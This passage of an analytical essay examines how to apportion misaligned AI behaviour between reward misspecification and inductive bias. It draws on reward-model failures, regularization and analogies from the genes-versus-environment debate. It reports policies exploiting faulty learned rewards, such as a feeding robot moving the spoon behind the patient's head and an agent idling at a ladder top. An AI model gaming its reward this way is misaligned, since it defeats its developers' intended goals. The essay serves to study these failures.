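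How we classify a failure can depend on what we count as part of the objective. In the maze with red doors, suppose that one network heads for doors and another heads for red things, and that both do equally well in training. The squared weights sum to 9 in the first network and 4 in the second. With λ′ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.45 and 0.2, so the network that heads for red things has the lower total loss. If the objective is everything that training minimizes, the wrong policy did better on it, and the later trip to a red bucket is an objective error. If the objective is only the reward, the two policies did equally well on it, and the trip is a generalization error. The design objective, as the term is used here, doesn't include the penalty, but ordinary usage isn't consistent. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, list weight decay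 among the explicit inductive biases, and also say that explicit regularization enters the training objective directly.

Decay and penalty aren't equivalent under every optimizer. With Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, moving the term from one file to the other produces a different network. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's past gradients. If the penalty is in the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would under true weight decay. If one weight's gradients are usually 100 times as large as another's, the penalty shrinks the first weight only about a hundredth as much. Loshchilov and Hutter therefore proposed applying the decay separately, and *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that this version has outperformed the original Adam.

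### A penalty that nobody wrote

An inductive bias can act like an extra term in the loss even when no line of code contains one. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, found such a term in ordinary gradient descent, which computes the downhill direction, takes a step of size h, and repeats. The slope usually changes along the way, so a step in a straight line departs from the exact downhill path. Barrett and Dherin showed that each step lies closer to the downhill path of a modified loss:

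Ẽ(θ) = E(θ) + (h/4)‖∇E(θ)‖²

E is the original loss, and the added term penalizes steep places.

We can check this with a single weight. Let E = θ²/2, with θ = 1 and h = 0.1. The gradient is 1, so gradient descent moves θ to 0.9. The exact downhill path on E reaches e^−0.1, or about 0.9048, in the same time. The modified loss is 0.525θ², and its downhill path reaches e^−0.105, or about 0.9003, which is roughly fifteen times closer to the gradient descent result.

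Barrett and Dherin proved the result for full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, with a smooth loss and a moderate step size h. The error for one step is then of order h³, compared with h² for the original loss. They couldn't calculate the exact limit on h for real networks, but their experiments suggest that the usual learning rates mostly fall within it. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), training on small batches gives a similar penalty for each batch. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the analysis to Adam. The method still assumes smoothness (*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2021).

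The modified loss has the same global minima as the original, but a large network usually has many of them, and the penalty affects which one training reaches. In a model with two weights whose product had to equal a fixed number, Barrett and Dherin found that larger steps led to solutions with smaller weights. When they trained an image classifier with small steps, adding the penalty explicitly to the loss improved its accuracy on new images. A developer can therefore favor much the same solutions by choosing a larger step or by editing the loss.

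Rudoler and colleagues developed a way to estimate such hidden penalties from a network's training. Their method recovered Barrett and Dherin's coefficient and reproduced a known result about early stopping, which means ending training before the loss reaches its minimum. In a linear regression, they replaced early stopping with their estimated penalty, trained to the end, and got the same weights.

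They had less success with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. They estimated a penalty on the squared weights to stand in for it, then retrained ten image classifiers with the penalty instead of dropout. The median accuracy was 98.35 percent with dropout, 97.86 percent with neither, and 97.85 percent with the penalty, so the penalty did not reproduce dropout's benefit. A more complicated penalty might have worked better. But we should be careful about saying that any inductive bias is really part of the objective, because we could invent an objective that any finished network minimizes, such as the distance between its weights and the weights it ended up with. That objective explains nothing, since nobody could have written it down before training. Barrett and Dherin's term is informative because it depends only on the loss and the step size,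 which the developer knows in advance.

### When the reward is itself a learner

Many developers of language models train a reward model instead of writing a reward function. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train the reward model, a separate network, to predict which answer people prefer. Its scores serve as the reward for the main model, the policy. The reward model has its own training data and inductive bias, so it can make generalization errors, which give the policy a faulty reward.

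Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated this with three simulated robot tasks. They compared pairs of recorded attempts at each task using a known true reward, so the feedback was correct. They trained reward models on more than 52,000 of these comparisons, then trained policies on the learned rewards and, as a baseline, on the true reward.

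| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the patient from the front. The reward model learned to favor a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have favored a shorter distance. The two are equivalent while the spoon is in front of the mouth. But the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher than the successful one, so poor optimization did not cause the failures.

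The policy did what its reward favored, so this is an objective error if we look only at the policy's training. If we look at the whole process, from comparisons to policy, it is a generalization error, because the system learned the wrong thing from correct feedback. Defining the design objective as the reward or feedback actually used allows both answers, because the reward is the faulty network and the feedback is the correct comparisons.

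Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. The reward model's inductive bias then determines which one it learns.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured this bias. They built reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and the same settings. They then asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward models score every possible one-word answer. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models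 already differed in the same way. The gap narrowed with more data, and about 100,000 comparisons were enough to close most of it. Reward models built from a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. A policy trained with one of these reward models therefore has an objective that partly reflects the starting weights of another network. (Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the policy's own starting model, which brings those starting weights into the objective too.)

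How good an objective is also depends on the policy, so we can't always judge a reward model without knowing which policy it will train. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a policy can learn extremely slowly even from a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. The same reward model may work well for another policy that produces different answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy from a different model family.

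### Mistaking means for ends

In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the recorded attempts did not rule out a misleading pattern. Marklund and colleagues describe a reward model that goes wrong for another reason. When people compare two short clips of behavior, they often consider what each is likely to lead to. They may prefer a clip in which the agent picks up a key, even though the key is useful only for opening a door later. The standard method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip, so the reward model learns to reward picking up keys for its own sake.

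The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives a reward of 0. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state. Each attempt gives a reward of −1 and succeeds with a small probability ε. Once in the intermediate state, the agent can stay indefinitely or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns a true reward of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5, because people value being close to the goal. Under the learned reward, always moving on earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues proved that, for large enough M and small enough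 ε, mixing even a little of a state's future value into its reward has this result. They also proved that the standard method produces such a reward in this example when people compare single moves, even with unlimited data.

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. In one experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

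Potential-based shaping can use the same values without causing this harm. The learned reward gives the agent a state's value on every step, whereas a shaping reward gives it only the change in value between two states, so an agent that stays put receives nothing extra (ignoring discounting).

It isn't obvious how to classify the original mistake. People compared the clips sensibly, so we could say that the reward model learned the wrong reward from good feedback. But the developers chose a method that handles such comparisons incorrectly, so we could also say that they misspecified the objective. Either way, the policy receives a faulty reward.

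### Drawing the line by convention

The best reply is that engineers change rewards and networks separately every day, and learn a lot by doing so. When Pan and colleagues enlarged their traffic agents' networks, they could easily say that they had left the reward unchanged. The equivalences are also limited. The shaping equivalence needs a table of values, the weight decay equivalence fails under Adam, and a simple penalty couldn't replace dropout. Starting values can't imitate every reward either. In the maze where R also rewards cupboards, no choice of starting values will help an agent that explores and trains for long enough, because entering the nearest cupboard remains the best policy under R.

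A line between the objective and the inductive bias can be useful even if others could reasonably draw it elsewhere. Accountants have to decide whether a repair counts as maintenance or investment, and their figures are comparable only if they follow the same rule. People who study misaligned behavior would likewise need to agree on a few rules before comparing their results.

Anyone apportioning a misaligned behavior between objective error and generalization error would have to decide which terms belong to the objective. It could be the reward before shaping, the reward after shaping, or everything that training minimizes, including penalties on the weights. If the reward is learned, they would also have to choose between the reward model's scores and the human comparisons behind them. If the policy has been through earlier stages of training, they would need to say whether to treat its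 starting weights as given or trace them back to earlier rewards. And since every learner has some inductive bias, they can't use a learner without one as a baseline, so they would have to specify which other learner they are comparing against.

Finally, they would have to specify what stays fixed when something else changes. Suppose a developer trains with SGD, a learning rate α of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.001, which is equivalent to a penalty λ′ = λ/α of 0.01 in the loss. The developer then halves the learning rate to see how much the optimizer contributes to a failure. If λ stays the same, the penalty doubles to 0.02, so by one description the loss has changed too. Keeping the penalty the same requires reducing λ to 0.0005. Both experiments could be described as changing only the learning rate, but they can produce different networks.

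## What did biology learn about apportioning a trait between genes and environment?

Biologists have argued for about a century over how to divide a trait such as height between genes and environment, even though a plant's genes are much easier to tell apart from its soil than an objective is from an inductive bias. Much of the argument concerns *heritability*, the proportion of a trait's variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. The argument became heated after 1969, when the psychologist Arthur Jensen used heritability estimates for IQ to attribute the gap in average scores between Black and white Americans to genes.

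The geneticist Richard Lewontin has probably been the most influential critic of such reasoning. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), first published in 1974, argues that geneticists who set out to analyze causes ended up analyzing something else.

### Bricks and mortar

Sometimes a geneticist has to choose between alternative causes. A disorder may come from two copies of a rare harmful gene, or from many common genes of small effect acting together with the environment. Studying families may show which it is, and the answer can affect both the treatment and the estimated risk for future children. A geneticist who wants to know how genes and environment produce height has a different problem, because both are at work in everyone. Lewontin thought the old nature versus nurture dispute came from confusing these two problems, as people looked for one cause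 or the other behind traits that always have both.

Explaining why the boat in CoastRunners circled the lagoon is mostly a matter of choosing between its reward and bad generalization. The agent that walked to the red bucket is more like the case of height, because its reward and its bias towards color acted together.

Lewontin compared genes and environment to two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But suppose one man does all the bricklaying while the other only prepares mortar. Comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would then be an absurd way to divide the credit. He thought it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment. In his view, when causes interact, nobody can divide a single outcome into amounts due to each.

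### Dividing the variation instead

Biologists usually respond by dividing the variation in a population, not the height of one individual. The standard model is

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Here Y is one plant's height and m is the average height in the population. G is the average for all plants with the same genes, and E is the average for all plants in the same environment. GE is the interaction, meaning the effect specific to this combination of genes and environment after accounting for the two separate averages. The last term, e, is everything else, such as measurement error. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher created the *analysis of variance*, which uses these terms to give each source a share of the population's variance.

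Every term in the equation is a height, so none measures genes or environments directly. A small E − m could mean that the environments hardly differ, or that they differ a lot but these plants don't respond. The averages also depend on which plants are in the population and where they grow.

Lewontin wanted biologists to study the *norm of reaction* instead, a table or graph that gives the trait for every combination of genes and environment. Suppose two strains of a plant grow to these heights, in centimeters:

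| | Cool | Mild | Warm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strain A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Strain B | 10 | 30 | 50 |

This table shows how each strain responds to temperature. How much of the variation is due to strain also depends on how many plants of each strain there are and where they are growing, so it can't be read from this table alone. The next table gives the shares for four populations with the same norm of reaction. The first three have equal numbers of each strain in every place.

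| Population | Total variance | Due to strain | Due to temperature | Due to interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% cool, 80% mild, 10% warm | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Half cool, half mild | 75 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All warm | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% cool, 80% mild, 10% warm, strain B only | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The heritability of height is 0 in the first population, a third in the second and 1 in the third, although the plants grow the same way in all three. The strains differ by 20 cm wherever the weather isn't mild, but both average 30 cm in the first population, so strain seems not to matter there.

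The table also shows one of Lewontin's stranger results, that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. If a farmer moves the first population into a warm greenhouse, temperature no longer varies, but the total variance rises from 40 to 100. If the farmer instead leaves the plants where they are and replaces strain A with strain B, the variance rises to 80. Jensen had described the genetic variance as what would remain if everyone had the same environment. In this example, the amount that remains depends on which environment they share, and is 100 in the warm greenhouse but 0 in a mild one.

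### When the effects simply add

Lewontin allowed one exception. If genes and environment have *additive* effects, meaning that two strains differ by the same amount in every environment, the analysis of variance can recover how the trait responds to both.

Geneticists often assumed additivity, for reasons Lewontin thought weak. One was that it is a good first approximation. But the approximation is good only near the population average, so it can't support conclusions about very different environments. Another was that studies often find little interaction. Lewontin replied that a study covering a narrow range of environments, such as one of plants that all grow in mild places, will usually miss most of the interaction that a wider range would reveal.

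Lewontin also gave evidence that real norms of reaction cross. The geneticists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky had measured how well fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few kinds survived poorly at every temperature, but most were sensitive to temperature in different ways, and many of their norms crossed. This is only one trait in one species, and Lewontin admitted that such evidence was hard to get. He thought it was impossible to get for complex human traits, because nobody can raise people with the same genes in a range of environments.

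### Phenylketonuria

Even a heritability of 1 doesn't mean a trait is hard to change. Phenylketonuria is a rare disorder in which a child inherits a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent and can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up and damages the brain, usually causing severe intellectual disability. Children who start a low-phenylalanine diet soon after birth and keep to it largely avoid this harm.

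In a population where every child eats ordinary food, genes alone determine which children suffer damage from phenylketonuria, so the heritability of the damage is 1. The remedy is still a change of diet, even though diet explains none of the variation. Lewontin made the same point about inborn errors of metabolism, which include phenylketonuria. He wrote that they would be "forever incurable" if a heritability of 1 ruled out environmental remedies.

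We get the opposite result in a group of children who all have phenylketonuria, only some of whom receive the diet. If we treat their faulty genes as identical, the heritability of the brain damage in this group is 0, because only their diets differ. Someone who looked only at this group might conclude that the disorder has nothing to do with genes. The heritability changed from 1 to 0 because we chose different children, while the effects of the gene and the diet on the brain stayed the same.

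### Contribution and difference

Gravity and electricity can act together on a particle, and we can still say which accelerates it more. So the fact that genes and environment act together can't be the whole reason a trait is hard to apportion between them. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, Sober (2010) explains that we can apportion the particle's acceleration because we have one law for the gravitational force that mass produces and another for the electrical force that charge produces. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 6 meters per second squared, and electricity alone by 2 in the same direction. The total is 8, and gravity contributes 6 of it.

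This answer is local, in the sense that we can find it by examining the particle and its surroundings, without asking about any other particle. (Lewontin used "local" almost in the opposite sense, for a result that holds only in the population it came from.)

Sober, a philosopher of biology, distinguished how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. The two are the same for the particle, since removing gravity would reduce its acceleration by 6, but not for height. Sober uses the example of a person called Jane. Suppose the table below gives the height in centimeters that she would have with various genes and environments, with her actual height in the top left corner.

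| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genes 1 | 180 | 175 | 160 |
| Genes 2 | 175 | 170 | 155 |
| Genes 3 | 160 | 155 | 140 |

If Jane lives in a town where people have genes 1 or 2 and grew up in environments 1 or 3, her environment made the bigger difference to her height. She would be 5 cm shorter with the town's other genes, and 20 cm shorter if she had grown up in its other environment. If she lives in a town where people have genes 1 or 3 and grew up in environments 1 or 2, her genes made the bigger difference. Moving from one town to the other as an adult would not change Jane's height, but it would change whether her genes or her environment counts as having made the bigger difference.

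Neither town helps us say how many of Jane's 180 cm came from her genes, because she needed both genes and an environment to grow at all.

### A common currency

The effects in Jane's table are additive. Genes 2 make her 5 cm shorter in every environment, and environment 3 makes her 20 cm shorter whatever her genes. As Lewontin said, additivity makes those differences easy to state. But it isn't sufficient for a local answer, because we still have to look at neighboring cells to find out which factor mattered more, and we still can't divide the 180 cm between genes and environment.

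To show what is missing in reality, Sober imagined that bodies grow by collecting height particles, some from the genes and some from the environment. A person's height would be the number of particles. We could then examine Jane alone and count, say, 100 particles from her genes and 80 from her environment. The contributions of genes and environment would be measured in the same unit, just as the effects of gravity and electricity are both measured as forces.

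With a common currency, additivity isn't necessary either. Suppose a good diet supplies 80 particles and also stimulates Jane's genes to supply 100. A poor diet supplies 50, and her genes then supply only 60. Someone else's genes supply 60 on either diet. The effects interact, because Jane's genes give her an advantage of 40 cm on a good diet and none on a poor one. We can still count where each of her 180 particles came from. (This wouldn't tell us how much difference the diet made. A poor diet would leave her 70 cm shorter, which is more than the 30 particles by which the two diets themselves differ.)

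Lewontin thought we could count how many bricks each of two men laid in a wall only if the two causes were "utterly independent", but this seems too strict. If one man lays 100 bricks when he works alone and 150 when he has someone to race against, their work interacts, but we can still count who laid what. We might disagree about who deserves the credit for the extra 50.

Sober's other example is a cannon. If we ignore air resistance, the distance a cannonball travels over flat ground is

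d = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is its speed as it leaves the barrel, θ is the angle of the barrel, and g is the strength of gravity. A ball that leaves at 100 meters per second and 45 degrees travels about 1,020 meters. We understand the physics completely, but there are no meters that came from the angle and no others that came from the speed. We can say only how far the ball would have gone otherwise. Halving the speed would cost 765 meters. Lowering the barrel to 15 degrees would cost 510 meters, and lowering it to 5 degrees would cost about 843, so which factor made more difference depends on how far we imagine lowering the barrel.

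Taking the logarithm of this formula makes the effects additive, with one term for the speed and another for the angle, but we still have no way to divide the 1,020 meters between the two.

Knowing every detail of how causes work together doesn't guarantee that each has a share of the result. This matters for the red bucket because people may hope that better tools for looking inside a network will eventually show how much of a behavior came from the reward. Such tools might explain the behavior fully, as physics explains the cannonball, without finding a common unit for measuring the contributions of the reward and the inductive bias.

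### Northcott's farmer

Sober concluded that different sciences understand the problem of apportioning causes differently. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, argues instead that one formula works for both physics and biology. In this formula, the strength of a cause is the size of the effect with the cause present, minus the size it would have with a specified alternative in its place, keeping other relevant conditions fixed as far as possible.

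Northcott illustrates this with a farmer who has three strains of corn and three fertilizers. Each step up in strain adds 5 cm to the corn's height and each step up in fertilizer adds 30 cm, so the heights range from 75 to 145 cm. For a 145 cm plant with the best of both, the strength of its genes compared with no genes is 145 cm. The strength of its environment compared with no environment (Northcott suggests leaving the plant in interstellar space) is also 145 cm. Northcott sees no paradox in these adding up to twice the plant's height, because removing both would also reduce the height by only 145 cm. Compared with the average of the farm's other two strains or fertilizers, the strength of the strain is 7.5 cm and that of the fertilizer is 45 cm.

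All these figures are answers to Sober's question about difference. None of them is a share of the 145 cm, and Northcott's formula doesn't give us one. Its strength is that we have to name the alternative to use it.

Northcott's main complaint is that the analysis of variance doesn't do this. If the farmer grows equal numbers of every combination, fertilizer accounts for about 97 percent of the variation. But suppose she has a fixed budget for improvements. The table compares what it could buy in two cases.

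| Case | Change of strains | Gain in average height | Change of fertilizers | Gain in average height |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Best strain on two thirds of the field | 2.5 cm | Best fertilizer on half of the field | 7.5 cm |
| 2 | Best strain on the whole field | 5 cm | Best fertilizer on 40% of the field | 3 cm |

In each case she would divide the rest of the field equally between the other options. She should spend the money on fertilizer in case 1 and on the strain in case 2. The analysis of variance favors fertilizer in both cases because it depends only on what is already growing in the field. Northcott's example is additive throughout, so interaction doesn't cause the problem.

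### Two meanings of interaction

When critics pointed to interaction between genes and environment, Jensen replied that the analysis of variance could detect it and that a change of scale could remove it. For example, a fertilizer might raise one strain of plant from 10 to 20 cm and another from 20 to 40 cm. The second strain gains twice as many centimeters, so the effects of strain and fertilizer interact. On a logarithmic scale they don't interact, because the fertilizer doubles the height of both strains.

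*Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate* (Tabery, 2007), a history of these disputes, finds that Jensen and Lewontin used the word "interaction" for different things, and traces the two meanings to the 1920s and 1930s. Fisher wanted to measure how much of the variation in a population came from each source, and he called it an interaction when the separate effects did not add up. He thought interactions might be important but that nobody had shown they were. Lancelot Hogben, an experimental embryologist, wanted to know how organisms develop. He used the idea for variation that arises from the combination of particular genes with a particular environment during development, and he regarded it as fundamental.

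"Interaction" can mean either a physical process or a statistical result, and phenylketonuria shows how much the two can differ. In a child's development, the effect of the gene depends almost entirely on diet. But where every child eats ordinary food, an analysis of variance shows no interaction between the gene and diet, because diet doesn't vary. Moore (2018), in *Gene×Environment interaction*, finds the same ambiguity in psychology.

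Tabery tries to reconcile the two traditions by arguing that Fisher's statistic measures the dependence that interested Hogben when genes and environment both affect development, both vary in the population, and the effect of each depends on the other. This seems right, and it explains why finding an interaction is more informative than failing to find one. A negative result may mean only that the population didn't include the environments where the interaction would appear.

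A change of scale also can't remove an interaction when the lines cross, so that the strain that does better in one environment does worse in another. Tabery's example is a 2002 study of childhood maltreatment and antisocial behavior. People whose genes gave them low activity of an enzyme called MAOA scored slightly lower for antisocial behavior than other people if they had not been maltreated, but much higher if they had been severely maltreated. Which version of the gene raises the risk therefore depends on how the person was treated as a child. Later studies have had mixed success in replicating results of this kind.

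### In defense of heritability

Several philosophers think Lewontin went too far when he called heritability estimates useless. Neven Sesardic has defended these estimates for decades. *Heritability and Causality* (Sesardic, 2022), which dates from 1993, describes the standard objections as "greatly exaggerated". *Making sense of heritability* (Sesardić, 2005) argues that we can measure how much heredity and environment each contribute to psychological differences between people, and that doing so is worthwhile.

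Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, sets out one argument that heritability can be evidence of genetic causes even when nobody knows how the genes work. We believe that smoking causes cancer largely because the two go together in many large studies, even after researchers allow for other explanations, and because we think that changing how much people smoke would change how many get cancer. We believed it before we knew much about the mechanism. Similarly, if a trait has a heritability above 0 in a well-designed study, genetic differences go with differences in the trait, and changing the genetic differences should change the variation in the trait. That makes it more likely that genes are among the causes.

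Egeland doesn't claim that this always justifies a causal conclusion. One well-known difficulty is that genes can affect a trait through other people's behavior. If a country refused to send red-haired children to school, those children would read badly, and standard methods would attribute the whole difference in reading to genes. In Lewontin's more realistic example, genes affect skin color and employers discriminate by skin color, so economic success appears heritable in the analysis.

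Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, accept that result. They compare the red-haired children with imaginary children who inherit a liking for the smell of old books, surround themselves with books and do better on IQ tests. In both cases a genetic difference leads to a different environment, which affects the trait. Lynch and Bourrat argue that if we count the book lovers' advantage as genetic, we should count the red-haired children's disadvantage as genetic too. They think people resist this because they associate "genetic" with what is natural or unchangeable, and because they blame the government.

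Their rule is consistent, but anyone who hears that poor reading is genetic in that country will probably look for the wrong remedy. They also point out that people can get very different heritabilities for the same population if they draw the line between genes and environment in different places. Training in stages raises a similar problem. A reward in one stage can affect the starting weights for the next, and we have to decide whether to attribute the result to the reward or the learner.

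Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, distinguishes factors that could make a difference to a trait from those that actually do in a given population. Suppose there are four genotypes, and only one, which carries a mutation, raises the risk of skin cancer. In a population with only the three harmless genotypes, exchanging one person's genotype for another's would not change anyone's risk, so the heritability is 0. In a population with two harmless genotypes and the mutated one, exchanging genotypes would change some people's risk, so the heritability is positive. On this reading, each heritability correctly describes whether genetic differences cause differences in risk within its own population.

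Bourrat agrees with Lewontin that the heritability figure may not hold in another population, which may have a different mixture of genotypes or a different background, such as a diet that changes how skin responds to sunlight. But he points out that most causal claims in psychology and biology also depend on background conditions, so rejecting heritability for that reason would mean rejecting a great deal of other research. He recommends stating the population and conditions along with the figure, and checking whether the relationship holds when they change. He also says his account supports Lewontin's advice to think in terms of norms of reaction.

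Much of the remaining disagreement is about what people mean when they ask how genetic a trait is. Morris (2025), in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, argues that anyone who asks this wants to know how much genes explain differences between people in some population, even if they don't say which one. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, suggests that Lewontin and Sesardic have different concepts of genetic causation and different reasons for asking about it.

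The defenders make a good case that variance shares can be evidence about causes, but not that one person's trait can be divided between genes and environment. Egeland says it makes no sense to attribute 50 of someone's 70 kilograms to genes and the other 20 to the environment, and reports that researchers who work on these methods generally agree.

### Training the same model again

A single trained model poses much the same problem as Jane. Asking how much of its misbehavior came from the reward means asking how to divide one outcome between causes that acted together, and so far nobody has found a common unit for measuring their contributions. Giving each cause a share of the variation between models would answer a different question.

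But AI developers can run an experiment that Lewontin thought impossible for human traits. They can retrain the same network from the same starting weights, with the same random numbers, and change only the reward, or they can keep the reward and change the network. By training every combination of the rewards and networks they choose, they could make a table of a misbehavior's norm of reaction for those combinations. The experiments with mazes and fine-tuned language models already provide parts of such tables.

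Training the largest models many times would be very expensive, so most of the entries in these tables would have to come from smaller models, and a relationship that holds for small networks may not hold for larger ones. For example, the traffic agents stopped their cars on the ramp only when their networks were above a certain size. Two runs with the same reward and network can also produce different policies if they use different random numbers, so each entry should show how often the misbehavior occurs over several runs.

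A variance share also depends on which cases are compared, and this is a worse problem for trained models than for plants. A field contains a definite number of plants of each strain, so a variance share at least describes that field. There is no comparable population of rewards and learners. Suppose one laboratory investigates a model's misbehavior by training ten different networks on the same reward, and finds that only some of them misbehave. Another laboratory trains the model's original network on ten different rewards, and also finds misbehavior in only some cases. The first laboratory would correctly attribute all the variance to the learner, and the second would correctly attribute all of it to the reward.

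They could try to avoid the choice by using the population of models that companies have actually trained, but the makeup of that population reflects what is cheap and popular. If nearly all companies use similar networks, differences between networks will account for little of the variation in behavior, even if an unusual network would have prevented the failure. Likewise, the low-phenylalanine diet accounted for none of the variation among children when none of them were on it.

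Northcott's farmer has a better reason for her choice of alternatives, since she compares only the strains and fertilizers she could buy. A developer could likewise compare only the rewards and networks available for the next training run. But another developer with a different budget might then reach the opposite conclusion about whether the reward or the network made more difference to the same model.

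## What shares result when the two errors interact?

Suppose a laboratory trains 100 agents for the maze with red doors using each combination of two rewards and two networks. The faulty reward is given for any door, including cupboard doors, while the repaired reward is given only for the exit. One network learns color more readily than shape, and the other does the reverse. The laboratory then counts how many agents from each combination walk to a red bucket in a maze with blue doors. The rates below are invented.

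| | Color network | Shape network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty reward | 90% | 20% |
| Repaired reward | 10% | 5% |

Repairing the reward and changing the network together reduce the rate from 90 to 5 percent, a drop of 85 percentage points to divide between them.

### Which repair comes first?

The obvious method is to make the changes one at a time and credit each with the drop that follows it.

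| Order | Credit to the reward | Credit to the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the reward, then change the network | 80 points (94%) | 5 points (6%) |
| Change the network, then repair the reward | 15 points (18%) | 70 points (82%) |

Both rows add up to 85 points, but the reward accounts for nearly all of them in one row and less than a fifth in the other. Nothing about the original agents favors either order, since both faults were present throughout their training. If the laboratory repaired the reward in March and changed the network in May, the March repair lowered the rate by 80 points. But that figure depends on the order of the repairs, which the laboratory could have reversed without changing anything about the original agents.

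Measuring both changes from the same starting point avoids choosing an order, but the shares then don't add up to 100 percent. If we start from the original 90 percent, repairing only the reward removes 80 points and changing only the network removes 70, for a total of 150 points, or 176 percent of the drop. If we start from the agents with neither fault, the faulty reward alone adds 15 points and the color network alone adds 5, for a total of 20 points, or 24 percent of the drop.

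The mismatch comes from the interaction. With neither fault the rate is 5 percent, so if the effects of the two faults simply added up, the rate with both would be 5 + 15 + 5 = 25 percent. It is actually 90 percent, which is 65 points higher. The general formula for this interaction term is

I = (rate with both faults) − (rate with only the faulty reward) − (rate with only the color network) + (rate with neither)

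which here is 90 − 20 − 10 + 5 = 65. Repairing the reward first credits all 65 points to the reward, and changing the network first credits them all to the network.

### Wage gaps

Economists have the same problem when they study differences in pay. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, published in 1973, divides the gap in average wages between two groups into an explained part and an unexplained part. The explained part comes from differences in characteristics such as education and work experience. Researchers often use the unexplained part as a measure of discrimination, although Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, warns that it also includes the effects of anything they didn't observe.

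Suppose the men at a company have an average of 10 years' experience and earn $3 an hour for each year, while the women have 8 years' experience and earn $2 an hour for each year. The men earn $30 an hour on average and the women $16, so the gap is $14. The men's two extra years are worth $4 at the women's rate and $6 at the men's rate. Experience therefore explains either $4 or $6 of the gap, depending on which group's rate we use.

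The choice of reference can even change whether a factor seems to increase the gap or reduce it. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found an example among intensive care patients with moderately raised heart rates. The men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference, they accounted for −0.7 points, as if the men had arrived in slightly better condition. (Neither the −0.7 nor the total gap was statistically significant.)

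These reversals were more common with a more sophisticated model. Quintero and colleagues analyzed 139 subsets of the patients and found at least one reversal in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained transformer. Most of the reversals were not statistically significant, but significant ones also became more common, rising from 2 to 19 at the 5 percent level. The researchers recommend always reporting the results for both reference groups.

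Another option, proposed in *A general decomposition formula with interaction effects* (Biewen, 2014), is to report the interaction separately. In the company's case, $4 of the gap comes from experience, $8 from the different rates of pay, and $2 from the combination of the two. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (Naszodi, 2021) defends this approach with the example of instant coffee, which requires both powder and water. It would be arbitrary to credit all the pleasure of the drink to whichever ingredient was added last.

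This makes the order irrelevant, but we still have to choose a starting point. Jann gives one version of the three-part formula from each group's point of view. If we start with neither fault, the three parts for the maze agents are 15, 5 and 65. If we start with both faults and remove them, the parts are 80, 70 and −65. Both sets add up to 85. Anyone who has the four original rates can work out either set, so a laboratory that publishes the rates doesn't have to choose.

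### Cases that count twice

Many epidemiologists don't expect the shares to add up to 100 percent. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a model in which a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions, called component causes, that inevitably produces a disease. Removing any one component cause stops that sufficient cause from producing the disease.

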